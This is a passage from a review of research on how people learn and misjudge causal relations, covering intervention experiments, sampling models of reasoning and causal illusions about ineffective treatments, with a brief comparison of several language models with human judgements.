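Thirty online workers had 45 seconds with each of 23 such systems and could hold one slider at a time. They classified 82 percent of the possible links correctly, while guessing would have scored 33 percent. Answering "no link" every time would have scored 61 percent, which is a fairer comparison, since most of the possible links did not exist. The workers identified the whole system 79 percent of the time when it had one link and 7 percent when it had four.

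Of people's errors, 82 percent were links that did not exist, compared with 59 percent expected from random errors. When one slider affected another only through the third, people correctly left out the direct link just 16 percent of the time. The sparse-and-strong prior cannot explain this, because someone who expects few causes should draw too few links. A prior that favours many links cannot explain it either, because it would lead people to add links everywhere, and they usually left out the link correctly when no indirect route connected the two sliders.

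An ideal learner would have classified every link correctly from the data that the 30 participants generated, while a learner who judged one pair at a time would have classified 89 percent correctly. The one-pair learner best fitted the answers of 21 participants, and the ideal learner best fitted those of four.

People may also have taken the question to include indirect causes. Most people would say that wolves changed Yellowstone National Park, although many of the changes happened because the wolves affected where the elk went. Davis and colleagues doubt that this reading explains the errors, because their instructions included a video of a chain without the extra link. They add that people reported indirect links less often than direct ones. The one-pair model predicts this, since an indirect effect arrives later and with more noise, but people who sometimes counted indirect causes would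 produce the same pattern.

### When effects come one by one

People seem less likely to add a false arrow to a causal chain when the timing is clearer. In *Active causal structure learning in continuous time*, Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2023) asked 74 people to work out how the parts of a device activated one another. People could activate a part up to six times in 45 seconds, and each effect followed its cause after about 1.5 seconds. In a chain from A to B to C, activating A made C light up once, whereas an extra arrow from A to C would normally have made it light up twice. Only 15 percent of people added the extra arrow.

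Overall, people classified about 60 percent of the connections correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. An ideal learner given the same events would have classified 97 percent correctly when the delays were regular and 94 percent when they varied. So people had produced nearly all the evidence they needed but could not fully use it.

People scored 51 percent on devices with loops and 67 percent on the others, whereas the ideal learner did better on devices with loops. People also did worse with loops in the 2017 experiment, which used similar devices. Devices with loops produced 0.79 events per second, against 0.22 for the rest, and each extra event multiplies the number of ways to match effects to causes. On 5 percent of the trials there were more than 10^15 ways, so the researchers had to leave those trials out of the calculation.

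People seemed to know their limits, waiting an average of 9.4 seconds between activations on devices with loops and 5.5 seconds on the others. The best performers produced evidence that was informative but not crowded. In a second experiment, 95 people could also block a part to stop it from activating. They still scored about 60 percent, though some of the new devices were more densely connected.

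Gong (2023), in *Causal induction in time*, found that an approximate method matched people's judgements better than the ideal calculation did. The method simulates what each possible link would produce and compares a few summary statistics with what actually happened. It considers only nearby events and one part of the graph at a time.

### Learning only while acting

*Less is more* proposed a narrower kind of attention, in which people learn from a system like the sliders only while they are holding one of the variables, and then only about what that variable affects directly. In three experiments testing this with 298 people, participants held a slider for 42 to 44 percent of each one-minute trial. They chose the correct value for about 60 percent of the links, from five options ranging from strongly inverse to strongly positive.

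The researchers then gave the data from the last two experiments to simulated learners and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means the learner found the exact graph. A learner with the narrow focus scored 0.86 and 0.88. A learner that also judged one pair at a time, but used the whole trial, scored 0.87 and 0.89. The narrow learner did almost as well despite ignoring more than half of the data. A model with this focus also best described about half the participants, more participants than any other model did.

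The loss is small because a slider held at 100 gives much more evidence than one left alone. With the settings Davis and colleagues used, holding a slider at 100 moves its effect by an extra 10 points per step, twice the size of the noise. A slider that nobody is holding usually stays within 11 or 12 points of zero and moves its effect by about one point. The strength of the evidence grows with the square of the movement, so each step with the slider at 100 gives roughly as much evidence as 75 steps without any action.

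A narrow focus can still make learning worse. When the simulated learners used the most informative interventions instead of the ones people chose, the narrow learner did worse than the one that used all the data. It also learns nothing from watching, though people can in simple cases. Both learners judged one pair at a time, so their near tie doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, that shortcut loses.

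The shortcut can also make people miss real links. In one of the systems, police action lowered public happiness directly but raised it indirectly by reducing crime. The two effects partly cancelled, and people tended to miss the direct one. The PC algorithm can miss links for the same reason.

The last two experiments also varied people's priors. Participants first drew the graph they expected for variables such as crime, police action and happiness. The computer then used either that graph or the same graph with every arrow reversed. Participants scored 0.039 higher in one experiment and 0.029 higher in the other when the system matched their expectations. The prior clearly influenced the answers of about 30 percent of participants. In the last experiment, this group made fewer mistakes about indirect links than the others, but only when their prior was right. So an accurate prior can make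 up for a shortcut, because someone who already expects a chain does not have to discover it from the data.

### Following changes instead of values

Some shortcuts improve people's judgements. Suppose a patient takes a varying dose of a drug and records a symptom score for ten days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
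| Symptoms | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The dose and the symptoms have a positive correlation of 0.58, which suggests that the drug is harmful. But from day to day they always move in opposite directions, and the correlation between their daily changes is −1. Both rise over the ten days, perhaps because the illness is getting worse and the doctor is raising the dose in response. Looking at daily changes removes this trend, and statisticians also use this method.

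Soo and Rottman's *Causal Strength Induction From Time Series Data* tested whether people use the changes from one observation to the next when they judge causal strength. In a typical case, 20 pairs of values had a correlation of 0.70, but the researchers ordered them so that the changes had a correlation of −0.97. People saw the pairs one after another as doses of a drug and sizes of a microorganism, then judged how strongly the drug affected size. The order would not matter to someone who considered only the values, but the changes influenced 38 of 50 people in one experiment and 45 of 51 in another. When the values were negatively correlated and the changes positively correlated, people on average judged the effect to be positive. In the opposite case their average judgement was close to zero, so they did not fully correct for the trend.

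People relied on changes less when they saw numbers instead of moving sliders, although numbers are more precise. In a further experiment, memory for the first or last few observations did not explain the results, and 86 of 101 people again followed the changes. Later experiments suggested that people mostly use the direction of a change, not its size. This makes the task easy, because a person only has to count how often both variables rise, both fall, the first rises while the second falls, or the reverse. These four counts form a contingency table of changes.

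The habit does not suit every system. In Davis and colleagues' experiment, models that used only the direction of changes fitted people's answers hardly better than random guessing. Participants usually dragged a slider to one end and held it there, so the effect kept changing after the cause had stopped. Someone who counted only simultaneous changes would have missed much of the evidence.

### Reasoning about a graph one already knows

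People make errors even when they know the causal graph. Suppose someone eats prawns on half of all evenings, and pollen is in the air on half of all days, regardless of what they eat. Each causes hives 80 percent of the time, and hives come on their own 10 percent of the time. If the person has hives, the probability that they ate prawns is 66 percent. Learning that there was pollen lowers it to 54 percent, because the pollen may account for the hives. This is called *explaining away*. Learning that there was no pollen raises it to 89 percent. If nobody knows whether the person has hives, learning about the pollen should leave the probability of prawns at 50 percent.

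In 2017 Rehder and Waldmann gave 48 students problems of this form about weather, economics and society. For example, students read that urbanisation and low interest in religion each increase social mobility, then rated how likely one cause was, given the other facts. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students explained away, but more weakly than they should have. They also thought one cause was more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Rehder and Waldmann called this a "rich-get-richer" pattern.

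Prior beliefs could produce this pattern. Someone who suspects that an unseen factor causes both urbanisation and low interest in religion would be right to infer one from the other. But the researchers told some students that urbanisation increased mobility and others that it reduced mobility, and neither this difference nor the topic had a significant effect. Specific beliefs about society therefore seem an unlikely explanation, though a general feeling that causes tend to occur together could still explain the pattern.

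### Sampling from typical cases

Davis and Rehder's *mutation sampler* of 2020 explains these errors by the way people calculate. It assumes that people imagine concrete cases and count them:

1. Start with a typical case, in which either all the variables are present or all are absent.
2. Imagine changing one variable, chosen at random.
3. If the new case is more probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise count the old case again.
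4. Repeat a limited number of times, then answer from the proportions among the cases.

With enough steps, the proportions become exactly right. But in a range of experiments, the best fit came from chains of only about 13 cases on average. A short chain stays close to its starting point, so it contains too many cases in which everything is present or everything is absent. The table shows the result of pooling many chains of 12 cases in the prawn example.

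| What the person knows | Correct probability of prawns | Probability from chains of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pollen | 50% | 54% |
| No pollen | 50% | 36% |
| Hives | 66% | 68% |
| Hives and pollen | 54% | 59% |
| Hives and no pollen | 89% | 87% |

The samples make prawns more likely when there is pollen, which violates independence. The pollen also explains away the prawns less than it should, lowering their probability by 9 points instead of 12. The same process therefore produces both of the students' errors, without any mistaken belief about prawns or pollen. Davis and Rehder found more direct evidence by asking people to make up data to match causal graphs. The invented cases contained the same excess of typical ones.

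Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023), in *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, looked at the spread of individual answers as well as the averages. Short chains of samples often miss the cases that a question is about. For one type of question, a chain of 12 samples contained both of the cases needed for a comparison only 18 percent of the time. Otherwise the model's answer had to be 0, 50 or 100 percent. People often answer 50 percent, but they tend to avoid 0 and 100.

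Kolvoort and colleagues therefore added a prior over the answer itself. If a person imagines n cases with the event and m without it, the estimate becomes

(n + β) / (n + m + 2β)

The prior has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. With β = 1, someone who imagines a single case in which the event happens will answer 67 percent instead of 100. In a comparison using 243 judgements from each of 43 people, the version with the prior did better than the original for every person. Its predictions of average answers were typically off by 2.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the original. A full account of people's errors may therefore need both limited computation and a prior, though this prior concerns which answers are plausible, not how causes behave.

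The results for time pressure fit the limited-computation explanation less well. People had 3, 9 or 20 seconds to answer, and someone with less time should be able to imagine fewer cases. But the best-fitting values, including the number of cases, did not differ significantly between the deadlines. People may stop after about a dozen cases even when they have time for more, or the number may measure something other than how much they calculate.

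### Language models on the same problems

Dettki and colleagues gave Rehder and Waldmann's problems to four language models, all from 2024 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Google's Gemini Pro. The rank correlation with people's answers was 0.63 for both Claude and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini. GPT-4o and Claude explained away more strongly than people did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini did the opposite, rating a cause as more likely when the other cause was present, and they also violated independence more than people did. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent.

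The models' answers varied more with the topic than people's did, which suggests that the models relied more on what they had learned about economics or society. GPT-4o also treated the causes as almost perfectly reliable, although the problems did not say so. Some of the differences may come from the procedure, since people answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle, while the models had to reply with a number and nothing else. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, and a model that can write out its reasoning could calculate the answers directly.

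## False causes and misjudged effects

People can also go wrong on the simplest causal question, whether a treatment has any effect. Ambuehl and colleagues give these counts for 120 patients.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 80 | 20 |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 |

Four in five patients recovered whether or not they took the medicine, so delta-P and causal power are both 0. People who see such data still tend to conclude that the medicine works. This is a *causal illusion*, the belief that one thing causes another when the data show no relation between them. The same error can feed prejudice. Suppose the table's rows stand for a majority and a minority, and its columns for people who committed no crime and people who committed one. People typically infer that the minority commits crime at a higher rate, a pattern that Hamilton and Gifford described in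 1976.

### Frequent recoveries and frequent treatment

In the usual experiment, people play a doctor, see patients one at a time, and then rate a medicine from 0 (not effective) to 100 (perfectly effective). The illusion that a useless medicine works grows when more patients recover and when more patients get the medicine. To separate the two influences, Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, had 85 people judge a useless medicine in four sets of 40 patients. When half the patients took the medicine, the average rating was 44 if 80 percent of patients recovered and 19 if 20 percent did. When half the patients recovered, the average rating was 43 if 80 percent had taken the medicine and 31 if 20 percent had.

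Frequent recovery therefore mattered about twice as much as frequent treatment. The effect of frequent treatment was less stable, and people who saw the frequent-treatment sets only in their second session hardly showed it. In two further experiments, people sometimes learned whether a patient had recovered before learning whether the patient had taken the medicine. The order made almost no difference, so the greater effect of recovery isn't explained by people usually seeing it last.

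People seem to have attended to how many treated patients recovered and how many stayed ill. The two sets with the highest ratings each had 16 treated patients who recovered, while the other two had four each. The set with the lowest rating also had 16 treated patients who stayed ill. Other experiments have similarly found that people give most weight to treated patients who recover and least to untreated patients who stay ill.

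Part of the illusion may come from the rating scale. If the scale starts at 0, a person who thinks the medicine is harmful cannot say so, and mistakes in both directions would still produce a positive average. Lovibond, Chow and Lee (2023), in *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells*, used a scale from −100 to 100. Three quarters of their 64 patients received the medicine, and three quarters recovered whether or not they received it. The two groups of participants gave average ratings of 24 and 30, so the illusion also appeared on this scale.

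In daily life, many illnesses pass without help, and people who believe in a remedy use it often. When people in experiments can choose whether to give an ineffective treatment, they give it more than half the time, according to *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, and using it more often strengthens the illusion that it works. Advice can also lead people to use a treatment more. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system labelled patients as more or less sensitive to a drug that did nothing, since 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Participants gave the drug to 78 percent of the patients labelled more sensitive and 37 percent of those labelled less sensitive.

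### An association that has not yet faded

One explanation is that people learn associations much as animals do. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce the illusion if we add a second cue, the general situation, which is present for every patient. The medicine and the situation both gain associative strength when a treated patient recovers, but only the situation gains strength when an untreated patient recovers. Eventually the situation alone predicts the whole recovery rate, and the medicine loses the strength it had gained.

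With a learning rate of 0.1 and patients in random order, the medicine in the opening table would reach an average strength of about 0.33 after 20 patients, then fall to 0.15 after 120 and almost to zero after 1,000. Chapman and Robbins showed in 1990 that the rule agrees with delta-P in the long run. If people learn by this rule, the illusion should disappear as they see more patients.

That prediction has not held up well. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* reports that the illusion can outlast long training. Some people keep the illusion as they see more cases, while others lose it.

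### A reasonable prior and unequal samples

A second explanation is that people reason well from a prior and have too few cases to overcome it. Suppose that before seeing any patients, someone expects half of them to recover, with or without the medicine, and that this expectation carries as much weight as ten real cases. For each group, we then add five recoveries and five failures to the real counts:

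treated: (80 + 5) / (100 + 10) = 77.3 percent

untreated: (16 + 5) / (20 + 10) = 70 percent

The medicine now seems to add 7.3 percentage points. The prior is the same for both groups, but the untreated group is smaller, so its estimate stays closer to 50 percent. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the gap shrinks to about one point, with estimates of 79.7 and 78.6 percent. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gershman and Cikara that makes this argument about stereotypes. In the crime version of the table, the same prior gives estimated crime rates of 22.7 percent for the majority and 30 percent for the minority, although the true counts give 20 percent for both.

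The direction of the error depends on the prior. A person who expected 80 percent of patients to recover would see no difference between the groups, and one who expected 95 percent would conclude that the medicine was slightly harmful.

Unequal samples cannot explain all of the results. In two of Shankar and colleagues' sets, 20 patients took the medicine and 20 did not. The same prior pulls both estimates equally far, so the gap between them is zero, yet people's ratings were 44 and 19. An explanation based on priors therefore also has to include an expectation about the medicine itself.

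The ideal learner uses the noisy-OR rule and starts by treating every strength of the medicine, from useless to perfect, as equally likely. The table compares this learner's average estimate of the strength, multiplied by 100, with people's ratings and with the Rescorla-Wagner rule at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Patients treated | Patients who recovered | People | Rescorla-Wagner | Ideal learner |
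|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 44 | 16 | 31 |
| 50% | 20% | 19 | 4 | 12 |
| 80% | 50% | 43 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 50% | 31 | 6 | 26 |

The ideal learner reproduces the effect of frequent recovery, as it did in Buehner and Cheng's experiment, because there is little opportunity to see a medicine's effect when most patients recover anyway. But it gets the effect of frequent treatment backwards. When only eight of 40 patients take the medicine, the learner has less evidence about it, so its estimate stays closer to the starting average of 50 and is higher than when more patients take it. People rated the less frequently taken medicine lower. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the direction of both effects correctly, though their relative size depends on the learning rate.

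Lee, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task*, measured the prior directly. They asked people to divide 20 balls among five statements about a chemical, from "strongly prevents" cell growth to "strongly causes" it. Before seeing any data, people put most of the balls on the two statements that it caused growth. After they saw 48 cases in which the chemical did nothing, "no effect" received the most balls. In a second experiment, about a drug, beliefs changed similarly, but a small illusion of causation remained. People therefore start with a belief in the cause and mostly correct it, at least when neither the treatment nor the outcome is very frequent.

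*Manipulating Prior Causal Beliefs Through Causal Mechanism Information Affects the Outcome-Density Bias* reports that giving 300 people statistics and an account of how a cause might work changed their prior beliefs about it. This altered the effect of frequent outcomes on their causal judgements, as a Bayesian model predicts. The effect disappeared in the condition where people began with almost no belief in the cause.

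### Expected recovery rates

If three of ten flu patients recover within a few days of taking a new medicine, most people will think it useless. They may think it remarkable if three of ten cancer patients recover, because they know that flu usually passes and cancer usually does not. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, tested the effect of such expectations with a story about something no participant had experienced. Participants played scientists on a space colony who wanted hostile aliens to hatch with a mutation that made them vulnerable. They could spray each of 50 eggs with a chemical, which in fact did nothing.

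Some participants first learned how common the mutation was by looking at 20 unsprayed eggs. Everyone then guessed how many of 100 eggs would have it. The last column shows how effective they later rated the chemical.

| Group | Expected rate | Rate among the 50 eggs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no earlier eggs | 40% | 70% | 51 |
| Experiment 1, mutation common in earlier eggs | 64% | 70% | 33 |
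| Experiment 2, no earlier eggs | 40% | 30% | 24 |
| Experiment 2, mutation rare in earlier eggs | 26% | 30% | 32 |

The illusion shrank when people expected the mutation to be common and grew when they expected it to be rare. The extra eggs gave people more evidence about what happens without the chemical, which could explain the first result but not the second, because that evidence should have reduced the illusion in both experiments. The difference in the second experiment was small, though, and only just statistically significant.

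Unequal samples again explain only a small part of the result. If someone sprayed 30 of the 50 eggs in the first experiment and gave an expected rate of 40 percent as much weight as ten cases, their estimates would be 62.5 percent with the chemical and 60 percent without it. That 2.5-point gap is far too small to explain a rating of 51.

The ratings line up better with a cruder calculation, the observed rate minus the expected rate. This difference was 30 points in the first row, 6 in the second, −10 in the third and 4 in the fourth, and ratings rise with it across all four groups. People may have compared the eggs they sprayed with what they had expected beforehand, and paid little attention to the eggs they left unsprayed. This is only a suggestion, because it rests on four averages from two experiments.

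### Differences that people invent

A third explanation starts from the untreated patients who recovered. Some other cause must have helped them, and delta-P measures the medicine's effect only if that cause was equally common among the treated patients. Suppose the doctor treated the sicker patients, of whom only 60 percent would have recovered without the medicine. If 80 percent of them did recover, the medicine cured half of those who would otherwise not have recovered. The same table would then be good evidence that the medicine is fairly strong.

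In a study by Ng and colleagues (2026), which Ambuehl and colleagues describe, people spontaneously assumed that untreated patients had stronger immunity or a milder illness than treated ones. Lovibond and colleagues had found similar explanations. Of 148 participants, 62 said untreated patients recovered because of their immunity and 32 because their illness was milder. Yet 85 credited treated patients' recoveries to the medicine alone.

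In Lovibond and colleagues' second experiment, people picked from a list the reason they thought treated patients had recovered. When half the patients had taken the medicine, its average rating (on the scale from −100 to 100) was 40 among people who chose the medicine, 30 among those who thought it was partly responsible, and 0 among those who gave the same reason for treated and untreated patients. *Illusory or normative?* reports that people rate the hidden causes as less likely to be present in treated patients, and argues that this lets them keep believing in the medicine without breaking any rule of good reasoning.

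If these assumptions cause the illusion, removing them should reduce it. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, told half of 260 people that a coin toss decided who received a headache drug, and showed them the coin before each patient. Three quarters of the patients recovered with or without the drug. People who saw the coin rated the drug no lower than the others did, at 54.5 compared with 52.5. In a second experiment with 260 new people, the researchers explained to one group that random assignment spreads other influences on recovery evenly between patients who get the drug and patients who don't. They excluded 26 people who failed a question about it. The ratings were again no lower with the explanation, at 50.5 compared with 48 without it.

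The coin did not change people's explanations either. In the first experiment, 58 percent of participants still credited the treated patients' recoveries to both the drug and something else, 24 percent to something else alone, and 16 percent to the drug alone. As in Lovibond and colleagues' study, those who credited something else alone rated the drug much lower, but this does not show whether the explanation or the rating came first. People may believe in the drug because they invent differences between patients, or they may believe in the drug first and then choose explanations that fit. The second possibility agrees better with the coin experiments, though neither experiment tested it.

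Barreiro and colleagues point out one defence that random assignment does not rule out. A person may accept that the two groups were equally healthy and still think a strong immune system makes the drug work better. This is a belief about how causes combine.

Giving people a specific alternative cause corrects false causal beliefs better than a general warning does. In a 2013 study by Vadillo and colleagues, people tried to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. They rated the joystick as less effective when asterisks, which they knew would stop the flashes, sometimes appeared. In 2018, MacFarlane and colleagues found that people offered less money for multivitamins after learning how often people recover with and without them and reading that modern diets already contain enough vitamins.

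### Real effects that look too small

People also underrate causes that do work. Ambuehl and Huang had people use a system of yes-or-no variables, then compared the effects they reported with the effects in the data they had seen. Many perceived effects only about a quarter as large as the true ones. If an action raised the chance of success from 30 to 70 percent, for example, such a person would think it added about ten points.

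A prior could explain this only if it were extreme. Suppose someone expects the same success rate with or without the action, then sees 50 rounds of each. For the prior to shrink the perceived effect to a quarter of its observed size, it would have to count as much as 150 rounds in each group, three times as many as the person saw. Few people could have such firm beliefs about a computer program they have just started using. Participants may instead have lost track of the counts, or given cautious answers because they were unsure.

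Relying heavily on prior expectations can lead people both to see false effects and to underrate real ones. Suppose a person expects any treatment to raise the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, and gives this expectation three quarters of the weight and the data one quarter. They will estimate that a useless treatment adds 15 points, and that one that really adds 60 points adds only 30. A group of such people would make both errors, even though everyone in it learned something from the data.

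People seem to do better when the variables are quantities such as doses and temperatures, perhaps because learners get more information from a measured quantity than from a yes or no. Ambuehl and colleagues report that Rehder (2025) asked people to estimate how steeply one such variable rises with another. The average estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the true values, though individual estimates varied a great deal.

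Causal illusions also occur when outcomes vary in size. In *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey found that people were more likely to believe in a useless treatment when good outcomes were frequent, as they are when patients simply recover or don't. *More means more?* reports illusions between uncorrelated events when causes vary in size too. So people may estimate the strength of a real relation well and still see a relation where none exists.

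### Reading causes from charts

Analysts often look for causes by eye, in charts that they can filter and rearrange. Jessica Hullman's *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* describes experiments on this by Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021). In the first, people saw charts of how many patients had a disease with and without a treatment, and divided 100 votes between a causal graph in which the treatment affected the disease and one in which it did not. The researchers told them that no other explanation was possible and that the two graphs were equally likely at the start. The correct split was therefore the probability an ideal learner would give each graph, calculated from causal support.

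The researchers summarised the answers with a straight line:

log odds of a person's answer = bias + sensitivity × true log odds

*Sensitivity* measures how much people's answers change as the evidence changes, and *bias* measures how far they lean towards one graph when the evidence favours neither. An ideal learner has a sensitivity of 1 and a bias of 0. Suppose someone has a sensitivity of 0.3 and no bias. When the data favour an effect by 100 to 1, an ideal learner gives the graph with an effect 99 votes, but this person gives it 80. When the data favour no effect by 100 to 1, this person still gives the graph with an effect 20 votes. If their bias were 0.5, they would give it 62 votes when the evidence was evenly balanced.

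Sensitivity was well below 1 with every type of chart, and people's answers were also biased. They gave too little weight to sample size, and in the charts that worked best they responded more to evidence against the treatment than to evidence for it. Charts that people could click to filter the data were not reliably better, partly because some designs did not lead people to make the comparison that mattered.

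In a harder experiment, people chose among four graphs, some of which included a gene that might distort the apparent effect of the treatment. The researchers asked 519 people how they had used the charts. About 45 percent gave uninformative answers, but about 80 percent of the rest described a strategy that should have been good enough. These people seem to have had more trouble judging how strong the evidence was than knowing what to compare. The participants were online workers, and professional analysts may do better.

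Hullman doubts that the comparison with the ideal learner is entirely fair. People may not accept that the graphs they are shown are the only possible ones, and it is hard to turn a vague belief into votes that add up to 100. A sensitivity below 1 may partly reflect this difficulty.

### Which departures are mistakes

Whether a person has made a mistake depends on what they had reason to assume. In the usual medicine task, participants aren't told why some patients went untreated. A person who supposes that doctors treat the sicker patients, as they often do, can sensibly conclude that the medicine helps. An experimenter who counts any rating above 0 as an error is assuming that treatment didn't depend on how sick the patients were, which the participant was never told. Ratings above 0 look much more like mistakes when participants know that a coin decided who was treated and understand why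 that matters.

A prior in favour of the medicine can be reasonable too, since people rarely test a medicine without some reason to think it works. If such a prior explains the illusion, seeing more cases should remove the illusion, as it mostly did for Lee and colleagues' participants. Where the illusion survives long training, the prior would have to be implausibly strong to explain it.

Some answers contradict each other whatever prior people hold. Blanco and Matute also asked participants to predict how many of 100 new eggs would carry the mutation with the chemical and without it. The group that rated the chemical's effectiveness at 51 out of 100 predicted, on average, 52 with the chemical and 60 without. These answers are inconsistent unless people understood "effective" in some unusual way. Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, have registered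 an experiment that applies this kind of check more broadly. It will test whether people's beliefs about three variables could all come from interpreting the data using some causal graph, even a wrong one.

People may also be able to tell events they caused from events they didn't, and still lean towards saying they caused them. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024), people gained or lost points, sometimes because of their own responses and sometimes regardless of them, and reported after each event whether they had caused it. They were right about 80 percent of the time, and their errors leaned towards "I did it". This bias was strongest after gains and stronger among people who were better at the task, so it does not simply reflect poor learning.

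A bias towards seeing causes can be sensible when a false belief does little harm, as when someone gives up prawns without good reason. It does more harm when the false cause competes with a real one. *Belief Miner* (Salim, Hoque and Mueller, 2024), drawing on a 2015 review of causal illusions by Matute and colleagues, reports that people who had come to believe in a bogus medicine later had less faith in one that worked, and that their trust fell further the more often they had used the bogus one.
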